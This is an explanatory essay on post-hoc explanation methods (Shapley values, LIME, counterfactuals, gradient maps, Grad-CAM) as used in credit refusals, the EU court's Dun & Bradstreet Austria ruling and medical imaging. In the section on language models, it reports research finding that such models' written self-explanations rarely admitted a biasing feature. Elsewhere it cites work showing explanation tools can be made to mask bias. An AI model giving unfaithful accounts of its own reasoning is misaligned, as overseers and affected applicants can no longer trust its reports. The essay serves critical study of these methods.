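The scores do not show whether a refused applicant needs to fix only one problem, as under the "both" rule, or both problems, as under the "either" rule. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) finds the same equal split when it applies Shapley's formula to evidence about default. Two indicators each get half the evidence whether they duplicate each other or are informative only in combination.

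The model runs used to compute the Shapley values are enough to tell the rules apart. Subtracting the outputs with A alone and with B alone from the output with both features present, then adding back the output with neither, gives −1 for the "either" rule and +1 for the "both" rule. A bank could record this interaction figure with the Shapley values without running the model again, and an examiner would then know whether the refusal came from an "either" rule or a "both" rule.

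### What the axioms guarantee

The ICO's guide gives SHAP a stronger endorsement than these examples support. According to its annex, SHAP can "axiomatically guarantee" that its figure for a feature's marginal effect is accurate. The axioms are real. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies a short list of conditions:

- The scores add up to the whole amount being divided.
- Two features that always have the same effect get the same score.
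- A feature that never changes anything gets zero.
- If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores.

These conditions determine how to divide v, but somebody must first choose v by deciding what replaces an "absent" feature. Baseline Shapley uses the value from one reference profile. SHAP usually averages the model's output over many substitute values, and *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes its two most common versions. The interventional version draws the missing values from the whole population, ignoring what is known about the applicant. The observational version draws them only from people who resemble the applicant in the features that are present.

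The choice of Shapley version can decide whether a notice is lawful. Suppose a model uses income and ignores rent, but rent rises and falls exactly with income across the population. In the observational version, switching in the applicant's rent reveals their income, so the expected output changes and rent receives half the attribution. This satisfies all the axioms, but the notice then lists a factor the model never used, while Regulation B allows only factors "actually scored". With the interventional version or a single reference profile, rent scores zero, but these versions can create hybrid applicants who could not exist. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore switch credit limit, balance and utilisation together, since utilisation is the balance divided by the limit.

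The result also depends on the scale used for averaging. Sudjianto and Burakov consider two equally likely cases with log-odds of 0 and 4. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, while averaging the probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05. Both figures are correct, but a bank that reports one without specifying the scale has left out information needed to interpret it.

The ICO's sentence would be defensible if it said that SHAP, when calculated in full, exactly divides the difference between one output and a stated comparison among the input features. Even that would be too strong for much everyday use, because the software estimates the values from a sample of feature combinations.

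The insurance supervisors' sample wording, in which driving history had a "40% impact" on a premium, is also ambiguous, because Shapley values can be negative and there is no single way to turn them into percentages. Suppose a customer pays £600 against an average of £500. Driving history added £80, the vehicle added £60, and the location took off £40. The £80 is 80% of the £100 difference, 44% of the £180 in total movements regardless of direction, and 13% of the premium. An insurer could honestly call any of these the "impact". "Compared with an average customer, your driving history added £80" would be just as short, and an examiner could recompute it.

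### Which approved applicant?

Changing only the reference profile can change the order of the reasons. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant with a recent serious delinquency was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The delinquency was the top reason when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit use was the top reason when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and were using 27% of their credit on average.

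Nair and colleagues list several options. They suggest that medians or other percentiles would be more reasonable than the profile lenders commonly use, which is at or near the best value of every feature. Another option is the approved profile closest to the applicant, which shows the smallest changes that would have reversed the refusal. That profile varies by applicant, so it is harder to explain to many customers, and it depends on the boundary between approval and refusal, which the bank has only estimated. A bank can also search for the closest approved profile while changing only the features that the applicant could realistically improve.

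Their procedure works with any of these, and their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the cutoff. The notice has to explain why the applicant was refused instead of approved, and a comparison with someone far above the cutoff brings in shortcomings that many successful applicants share. The CFPB's first example, which uses people who only just passed, supports their argument. But the CFPB also accepts a comparison with all applicants, so a bank could still pick the reference profile that produces the most convenient reasons. An examiner should ask for the profile and for evidence that the bank fixed it before seeing the results.

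### LIME and its neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). Its name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", and it takes a different approach from Shapley values. Instead of comparing the applicant with an approved one, it studies how the model behaves around the applicant. The software creates many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the results. The simple model g is the one that minimises:

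Σ over copies z of w(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + penalty for complexity

Here f(z) is the complex model's output for a copy z, and w(z) is the copy's weight, which shrinks as z gets further from the applicant. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

How quickly the weights shrink determines the size of the neighbourhood, and often no size is obviously right. Suppose a model's log-odds stay at −4 until utilisation reaches 50%, climb steadily to −1 at 80%, and are flat from there. An applicant is at 90%. If the neighbourhood covers only 85% to 95%, the model's output does not change within it, and LIME gives utilisation a score of zero. If it covers the full range, LIME gives utilisation a clearly positive score. LIME is working as intended in both cases, because paying off a little debt would not help this applicant but paying off a lot would help greatly.

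Nair and colleagues reject LIME for credit notices because a refused applicant and an approved one may be so far apart that no straight-line approximation around the refused applicant describes the model well between them. For the same model, a Shapley calculation with a reference profile at 30% utilisation would give utilisation a score of 3, the whole difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference profile. An overseer who receives a LIME explanation can conclude only that the model behaved roughly like this weighted sum within a stated neighbourhood, and only if the bank also reports how well the sum fitted.

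### Disagreement, and proofs of what the scores leave open

LIME and SHAP make different comparisons, so they probably won't always agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets, one of them about German loan applicants. The methods often disagreed about the top features, their order or their signs. The data scientists studied had no principled way to resolve these disagreements. Some preferred the method with the better theory behind it, while others judged plausibility by choosing the explanation that matched their intuition.

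LIME and Shapley values can disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. In the utilisation example, the LIME score of zero and the Shapley value of 3 are both correct. But a credit notice contains only the names of factors, so a reader cannot tell which one the lender measured.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear if the scores for a sum of models equal the sums of the individual models' scores. Someone might use these scores to judge how the model behaves near an applicant, such as whether slightly lower credit utilisation would reduce the predicted risk. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich family, such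 as neural networks, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to answer such questions better than random guessing.

A model whose only feature is utilisation illustrates why. If the reference profile has 20% utilisation and log-odds of −4, and the applicant has 60% and log-odds of −1, completeness requires the score for utilisation to be 3. The score is the same whether the risk is still rising at 60% or peaked at 50% and is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model to answer it. For example, a bank that wants to know the effect of lower utilisation can enter 55% and look at the result.

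The theorem describes the worst case, and lenders can rule out some bad cases in advance. Nair and colleagues discuss models built so that, for example, the predicted risk never falls as utilisation rises, and they use such a model in their case study. If an applicant's higher utilisation has a positive score in such a model, reducing utilisation cannot raise the predicted risk, but the applicant still cannot tell from the score how much a small reduction would help.

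Günther and colleagues generalize this observation. They consider every model the bank might have built that gives this applicant the same prediction, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this smaller set is less complex than the first, measured by how well its models can fit random noise. By this definition, SHAP explanations are uninformative about decision trees in general, but informative about trees with few levels. Explanations based on a model's slope at one point, which they say include LIME, become informative only with limits on how steep and how sharply curved the model can be. A bank could therefore make an explanation more useful by disclosing such limits, or by attesting that the explanation holds for a whole region around the applicant.

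Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions, one cannot deduce "any tangible information" from current explanations of single decisions. This is too strong for Baseline Shapley, whose scores correctly divide up a real difference between two known records. But the result does mean that an examiner who reads one applicant's explanation learns almost nothing about how a complex model will treat the next applicant.

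### Tests on lenders' tools and on their users

Worst-case proofs don't show how the tools perform on the models lenders build. The research organisation FinRegLab, working with the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested this in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). They applied tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, to credit models that ranged from simple to complex. In one of their tests for refusal notices, called an intervention test, they changed the features a tool had named and measured how much the predicted risk moved.

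Some of the tools reliably found features that drove the refusals, in complex models as well as simple ones. Others did considerably worse, and none was best at every task, so a lender's choice of tool and how it set the tool up mattered a great deal. These results are the best evidence for using such tools in credit notices. They support the claim that the named features substantially affected this model's prediction, but not that those features were the most important or that correcting them would have got the applicant a loan. A bank also can't rely on another company's good result, because its own model and settings will differ.

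The participants in these tests were cooperative. Günther and colleagues cite several demonstrations that a dishonest provider can make such tools show innocuous reasons for a biased model's decisions.

Staff can also misread scores that are correct. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists working with charts from SHAP and from a readable additive model, then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the charts displayed, and many trusted the charts too much. The researchers had planted common faults in the data, such as missing values, and some participants used the charts to rationalise patterns that should have alerted them. Since these participants built models for a living, bank staff who select reasons for notices or answer customers' questions about them are unlikely to do better without training.

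### Rudin's case for readable models

Lenders could avoid the precautions that post-hoc explanations need by using models that people can read. Rudin (2019) makes this case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues mainly that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it would be the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with a model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a user cannot tell whether a given case is one of them.

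Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. She argues that with structured data and meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once the data is carefully prepared. Many different models typically fit such data almost equally well, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. For example, a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

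Her central argument works better against LIME than against Shapley values. LIME builds an imitation of the model, and the imitation can be wrong. Baseline Shapley runs only the original model on chosen inputs, but its scores leave out a lot. Each lender would also have to test the claim about accuracy. If a complex model predicts default better, giving it up means refusing some people who would have repaid and lending to others who will not.

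Using a readable model does not settle which reasons to give, either. The model in Shanklin and colleagues' example consists of three additions, so anyone could read it, but the dispute over its principal reasons is just as hard to resolve. Participants in Kaur and colleagues' study also misread the charts of a readable model.

Even so, Rudin's proposal suits consumer credit unusually well, because the data are structured and lenders have used scorecards for decades. In a model that adds up separate contributions, each factor's share of the shortfall is exact because there are no joint effects to divide, and the lender has to justify only the reference profile. Requiring a lender to build such a model and report how much accuracy it would lose by using it is a modest demand. A lender that could not show a meaningful loss would have little excuse for making applicants rely on a post-hoc explanation.

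### When the lender uses a language model

Language models are far from the setting in which these tools work best. In the position paper *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) review six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the US and the UK, and argue that current tools cannot meet them for financial systems built on language models. One reason is the amount of computation SHAP requires. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each extra token doubles the number of combinations that an exact calculation must cover. That number is 32,768 for fifteen factors and about 3 × 10^150 for an application letter of 500 tokens.

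This objection is weaker than the number makes it look, because a bank could estimate the values from a sample or treat each paragraph as one factor, much as Nair and colleagues group features. Interpreting the scores would be harder. Deleting "no" from "no missed payments" makes the letter claim the opposite, rather than removing a piece of information from the application. A paragraph of free text also has no obvious reference profile.

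Guo, Wu and Yiu report that LIME's ranking of features for these systems varies substantially across repeated runs on the same input, so the main reason a bank gives a rejected applicant could depend on which run it kept. Asking the language model to explain itself in writing is no more reliable. In one early experiment they cite, only 1 of 426 explanations for biased outputs acknowledged the biasing feature.

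Guo, Wu and Yiu call for either fundamental advances in understanding language models or limits on their use that match what current tools can explain. They consider hybrid systems as one counterargument. A bank could, for example, have a language model extract the applicant's income and debts from documents and leave the decision to a scorecard. The reasons in the notice would then match the scorecard's calculation exactly. But if the language model had misread a payslip, the notice would correctly list "income" as a reason, and the applicant could find the mistake only by seeing the extracted figure.

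## Counterfactual explanations in a credit-scoring case before the EU court

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what that phrase requires. The judges suggested that a company might satisfy it by telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

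### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had given her only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight, and it argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, even though it had told CK nothing new.

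CK challenged the City's decision in court. The administrative court in Vienna noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, even though she had been assessed as unable to afford €10 a month. If that was the assessment, the explanation she received was unfaithful to it.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the other information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

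### What the judges decided

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must make clear which of her data it used, and the complexity of the system does not release it from this duty. A complex formula on its own would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. For profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result.

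The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful, which most of the official guidance on explanation tools does not. They are also slightly at odds with the judges' own suggestion of a counterfactual, which shows how a system behaves but not the procedure it follows. A cautious company would give both a list of the data it used and a counterfactual.

The judges were right that a formula is a poor explanation for a phone customer, but an examiner needs it. The ruling on trade secrets helps, because a company that claims secrecy must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer sees. The Court of Justice therefore rejected Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets. It did not say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself, although the Vienna court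 had asked about this.

The ruling applies to scoring companies as well as the firms that buy their scores. The law firm Arthur Cox points to a 2023 judgment, *SCHUFA*, which treats a score as itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when dealing with a customer. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Vienna court still has to decide CK's dispute, and the Court's interpretation binds other national courts facing a similar issue.

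### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) adds a second right. It covers an organisation's decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR's right, Article 86 isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it could help an applicant refused by a bank employee who had consulted a score.

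It is less clear when the right takes effect. The EU AI Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the amendment passed this year kept that date for the Act in general and postponed only particular duties and types of system. But DLA Piper gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III high-risk systems, and Article 86 concerns their output. A borrower who invokes the right before then may have to argue that it already applies.

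### Finding the nearest approved applicant

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals with the GDPR in mind. They believed that it contained no legally binding right to an explanation, and wanted companies to offer counterfactuals anyway. Their method searches for an altered input x′ that is as close as possible to the person's real input x but gets the desired output y′. The search minimises:

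λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises an altered input whose output misses the target, and the second penalises large changes. The program raises λ, the weight on hitting the target, until the output is close enough. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σ over features k of |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

MAD(k) is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely feature k varies among people in the data. Dividing by it gives less weight to changes in features that vary widely. Adding up absolute differences, rather than their squares, favours answers that change only a few features.

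Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income in thousands to twice their years at their current address, and approves anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant who earns 30,000 and has lived at the same address for three years scores 36.

| Version of the applicant | Income (thousands) | Years at address | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 30 | 3 | 36 | Refused |
| Higher income | 34 | 3 | 40 | Approved |
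| Longer at the address | 30 | 5 | 40 | Approved |
| Some of each | 32 | 4 | 40 | Approved |
| Better-paid job in another city | 34 | 0 | 34 | Refused |

"You would have been approved with an income of 34,000" and "You would have been approved after five years at your address" are both true. An applicant who reads only one of them will think the problem was income or a recent move, depending on which one it is.

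The distance measure determines which change counts as nearest. If the MAD is 10 for income and 4 for years, the income change has a distance of 4/10, or 0.4, and the address change has a distance of 2/4, or 0.5, so the lender reports income. If a second lender applies the same approval rule to the same applicant, but its customers' time at an address varies twice as much, the distance of the address change falls to 0.25 and that lender reports the address change instead.

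Wachter and colleagues found a more extreme case in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. They asked what changes to one student's data would have produced an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the answer included raising the student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the distance described above, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and only the entrance exam score changed.

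### True by construction

A correctly computed counterfactual is true of the model because the program has run the model on the altered input and produced the other outcome. The method therefore includes the intervention test and, unlike LIME, doesn't rely on an imitation of the model. An examiner with access to the model can check the counterfactual by running the model once on the altered input.

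That run confirms only that this change would have been enough. A smaller change might also have worked, because a search can stop at an answer that is better than similar ones and miss a better one further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result. The run also doesn't show that the change was necessary, since the applicant in the example could have left their income alone. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual and finds that nearly all existing methods produce only one type, a sufficient reason that applies to a single case.

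A counterfactual also gives almost no information about how the lender treats other applicants. Nobody can work out from "34,000 would have been enough" that a year at an address counts as much as 2,000 of income, or how the lender would treat an applicant who earns 20,000.

### When people try to follow the advice

People often treat a counterfactual as advice on how to get a better decision next time, which is called "recourse". Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that this use depends on four assumptions that people rarely notice.

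One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. The model run holds every other feature constant, but in real life other features can change too. In the last row of the table, an applicant reaches the advised income of 34,000 by taking a job in another city. The move resets the years at the address to zero, and the total falls from 36 to 34. If the applicant instead stays at the same address for a year and gets a raise of 2,000, the total reaches 40, although the income is still below the advised figure. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about income and length of employment. They add that an explanation gives no warning against changing a feature it omits.

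Counterfactual explanations also assume that changes to different features can be compared using the spread of the training data. On that scale, a change of 5,000 in income may equal one year in a job, but the scale doesn't measure how much time or effort either change would take a particular person. The explanation also ignores the rest of the applicant's life, such as better health insurance from a new job.

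The final assumption is that the model is stable over time, scores applicants higher the further they move in the recommended direction, and has only two outcomes. A model might score people with two to four years in a job above those with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target would be refused again. And a borrower who learns how to get a loan may be offered one at an interest rate she would never accept.

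Lenders could fix some of these problems by asking applicants about their circumstances, but Barocas and colleagues object that this would require collecting much more private information. Giving people many counterfactuals or letting them experiment with the model would also help, but could reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model. At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues argue, companies should disclose how they generate their explanations.

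### Choosing among true answers

One decision can have several true counterfactuals, a property called multiplicity, so the company can also choose which one to give. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), ten counterfactual algorithms gave widely varying answers for a single applicant in an Australian credit dataset.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe how a lender could choose an explanation that hides the role of gender. In their example, a model refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. If the lender's policy is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, it should tell her that she would have been approved if she were a man earning €28,000. To avoid this, the lender can look at the possible explanations first and then announce that it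 ranks them by distance. The top explanation is then that she would have been approved with an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31, which has a distance of 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the one that mentions gender. This explanation is true and the ranking rule is respectable, but the woman doesn't learn that her gender mattered.

Hinns and colleagues find that outside auditors can rarely detect such cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure. Cherry-picking often changes standard quality measures less than ordinary variation between counterfactuals does. The researchers recommend standardised, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. As with the reference profile for a US credit notice, an examiner should ask for proof that the lender settled on its method before seeing the results.

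An examiner checking the law school model for discrimination would find that the counterfactuals for the black students changed their race to white, which proves that the predictions for those students depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, so an examiner who saw only those might have thought that the model didn't use it. Wachter and colleagues state explicitly that if a counterfactual changes a protected characteristic, that is evidence the characteristic mattered, but leaving it unchanged isn't evidence that it was irrelevant.

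### Advice that jumps or expires

Similar applicants can receive very different counterfactuals even from an honest lender. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that this is sometimes unavoidable. They call an explanation recourse sensitive if it points towards a change the person can make to achieve their goal, whenever such a change exists. They call it robust if small changes in the input never cause abrupt changes in the explanation. For any reasonable definition of the person's goal, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

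The idea behind the proof can be shown with a single feature. Suppose a model refuses everyone who scores between 30 and 70 on it, and people can change their score by up to 25 points. Someone at 40 can get accepted only by moving down, and someone at 60 only by moving up. If the advice changed smoothly from "down" to "up" between them, it would have to tell someone in between to stay where they are. But everyone between 45 and 55 can get accepted by moving in either direction, so that advice would leave someone refused who could have been accepted.

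The theorem does not apply to linear rules such as the one in the table, but Fokkema and colleagues expect trouble with most of the more complex models used in practice. They would give up robustness before recourse, which is sensible, because the opposite advice given to people at 49 and 51 is true in both cases. The BIS paper on financial firms lists sudden jumps among the limitations of explanations, but a jump in a counterfactual does not by itself indicate an error. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting a set of options, which can change more gradually than a single answer.

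Advice can also stop working when the lender retrains its model. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) tested this with German credit data and 24 linear models of similar accuracy. With changes limited to 2 units, an applicant could on average be approved under 92.5% of the models by making a separate change for each, but only 57.2% of applicants had a single change that worked for all 24. With a limit of 5 units, 99.7% had one, so the obstacle was mostly the size of the change required.

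The smallest possible changes were especially fragile. Jabbari computed the smallest change that gave the desired result in all of 12 neural networks, then tried it on 50 new networks of the same design. It worked on all 50 in only 0 to 2% of cases, depending on the dataset. This is a harsh test, because a real applicant has to satisfy only one new model. But the smallest change leaves an applicant barely past the approval threshold, so a slight shift in the model can undo it. Changes that aimed for the widest margin did much better. On an income dataset, they worked on all 50 networks in 52% of cases when Jabbari limited them to 2 units, and in every case when the limit was 7.5.

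*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) shows, however, that robust advice, which builds in a safety margin, demands more effort from people and pushes them towards the behaviour of the majority, which disadvantages underrepresented groups. Ganesh and colleagues want lenders to share the burden. A lender updating its system can usually choose among several equally good models, and it could pick one under which more of its earlier advice still holds. Wachter and colleagues had suggested a simpler remedy, a contract in which the company promises the better outcome to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. The company would have to keep that promise even if the model changed, so it would bear the risk of its own updates.

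### Grounds to contest a decision

Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals don't reveal a model's inner logic. They argue that the people affected need instead to understand which facts led to the decision, to have grounds to contest it, and to know what to change. Someone who learns that a low income led to a refusal can check whether the lender has the right figure without knowing how a neural network processed it. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals may be insufficient where it matters how a system works, and don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess it for bias.

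The reply is strongest when an applicant contests an error. Holding everything else constant is unrealistic when someone changes jobs, but correcting a wrong income figure changes nothing else in the file. Even then, one counterfactual may not be enough. If the applicant in the table had really lived at the address for five years, an explanation that mentioned only income would give them no reason to check the address. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several diverse counterfactuals, which would make such an omission less likely.

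CK might have learned from a counterfactual that she would have passed the credit check if she had been older or lived elsewhere. She could hardly have done anything about her age, but either explanation would have given her something specific to challenge. The company would have to compute the counterfactual with the model that produced the refusal, and keep a copy of that model so that the data protection authority could repeat the calculation.

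## Saliency maps on medical images

A credit application has a few dozen named features, but a chest X-ray shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image models, has 50,176 pixels, each a feature that means nothing to a doctor on its own. Explanation tools for images therefore display their scores as a heat map over the image. A clinician might see a probability of pneumonia next to an X-ray whose warmest colours mark the areas the model supposedly responded to.

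Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) named the heat map and the confidence level of each finding as the most essential information a chest X-ray system could show them. One said that the map boosted his confidence "because I can see what it saw". But the map depends on the method that produced it, and the common methods measure quite different things.

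### What the guidance promises

The guide by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute includes a worked example about a hospital that uses a neural network to find tumours in scans. The network's designers add "salience mapping" and "class activation mapping" tools, which highlight the abnormal regions to help radiologists better understand the clinical basis of the prediction. The radiologist receives "a visual representation of the cancerous region", and the doctors may show it to the patient.

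This wording conflates two claims. A map can at best show which part of the scan the model responded to, and whether the tissue there is cancerous is a separate, medical question. If the model had responded to a pen mark on the patient's skin, a faithful map would highlight the ink. Under the example, the hospital should train staff to examine critically whether a result rests on appropriate logic, but the example doesn't explain how they could tell this from a coloured region.

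The ICO's annex on tools is more careful. In its entry on sensitivity analysis, another name for gradient methods, the ICO describes a calculation of how an input "has to be moved to change the output label". It correctly admits that such tools explain very little of the reasoning behind a result, but even its description of the calculation overstates what these tools do.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI software used in healthcare. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the FDA has called on developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Like the human oversight duty in the EU's AI Act, this assumes that people will recognise bad reasoning when they see it.

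### Gradient maps

Let s(x) be the model's score for pneumonia on image x. A simple gradient map gives pixel i the value:

M(i) = | ∂s / ∂x(i) |

Each pixel's value is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter, ignoring whether the score goes up or down. The software runs the image forward through the network, then works backwards from the score, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus. One backward pass gives the values for all 50,176 pixels, and the software turns them into colours.

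The map therefore shows which pixels would change the score fastest if each were altered slightly. These are not necessarily the pixels that produced the score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model with two inputs and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂) for every image, including one in which x₁ is zero and contributes nothing.

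A saliency map can also miss a pixel that matters. Suppose a score rises with a pixel's brightness until both reach 1, then stays at 1 however bright the pixel gets. If the pixel's brightness is 2, it is the only reason the score is 1, yet its gradient is zero. The gradient was also zero for the loan applicant whose credit utilisation lay on a flat stretch of the lender's model. The ICO's description therefore overstates what a gradient shows. A gradient gives the direction in which a very small change affects the score most, but not how large a change in that direction would be needed to change the label, or whether any would.

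A method called Integrated Gradients deals with flat stretches by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x̄ to the real one:

IG(i) = [x(i) − x̄(i)] × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂x(i) dα

If the baseline in the example is 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half. Multiplying it by the pixel's brightness of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole output.

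The baseline serves the same purpose as the reference profile in a credit notice, and it needs as much justification. Developers usually choose a black image, and the formula then gives every black pixel a score of zero, however the model uses it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, and a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) is a pocket of air in the wrong place. A black baseline therefore lowers the scores of the pixels that a radiologist would look at.

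Another variant, Guided Backpropagation, works back through the network and sets negative gradients to zero at each rectifier, a unit that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. Its maps are much sharper than plain gradient maps.

### Grad-CAM

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The most common method was Grad-CAM, a form of the class activation mapping in the British example, which appeared in 20 of the studies. Grad-CAM works on an image network's last convolutional layer, where the network has condensed the image into small grids called feature maps. Each feature map records where in the image one learned pattern detector responded.

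1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps. A(k, i, j) is the response of detector k in cell (i, j).
2. Find how strongly each detector affects the score, by averaging the gradient over the Z cells of its grid: a(k) = (1/Z) × Σ over i, j of ∂s / ∂A(k, i, j).
3. Add up the feature maps, weighted by these averages, and replace negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σ over k of a(k) × A(k, i, j)).
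4. Stretch the grid L to the size of the image and colour it in.

For example, suppose a grid has four cells and the model has two detectors. Detector 1 has a weight of 0.5 and a response of 4 in the top right cell. Detector 2 has a weight of −1, with responses of 2 in the top left and 4 in the bottom right. The weighted totals are 2 in the top right, −2 in the top left, −4 in the bottom right and 0 in the bottom left. After step 3, only the top right cell has any colour. The clinician sees one warm patch and doesn't learn that the model detected stronger evidence against the disease elsewhere.

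Unlike a gradient map, Grad-CAM thus shows which broad areas contained patterns that, on average, push the score up. ResNet networks, a common type, reduce a 224 × 224-pixel image to a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, used a set of pneumothorax X-rays on which experts had marked an average of 709 pixels. The typical abnormality on such images is therefore smaller than one cell, the smallest area Grad-CAM can show.

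Neither method covers part of the image to see whether the score drops. A clinician who says "the model relied on this area" based on either map is making a claim the software hasn't tested.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues ran their randomisation test on several image classifiers, including one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They scrambled the network's learned numbers one layer after another, from the output back to the input, until every layer was scrambled, and redrew the maps at each stage. They also scrambled single layers while leaving the others intact.

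Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores (whether a pixel counted for or against "bird") stopped matching the original almost immediately, but the outline of a bird was still visible with several blocks of layers scrambled, so someone who looked only at the picture would have missed the change.

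In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of a properly trained network, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. The researchers applied the same reasoning to medicine, arguing that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the maps didn't change, the maps did not explain how the scans related to the diagnoses.

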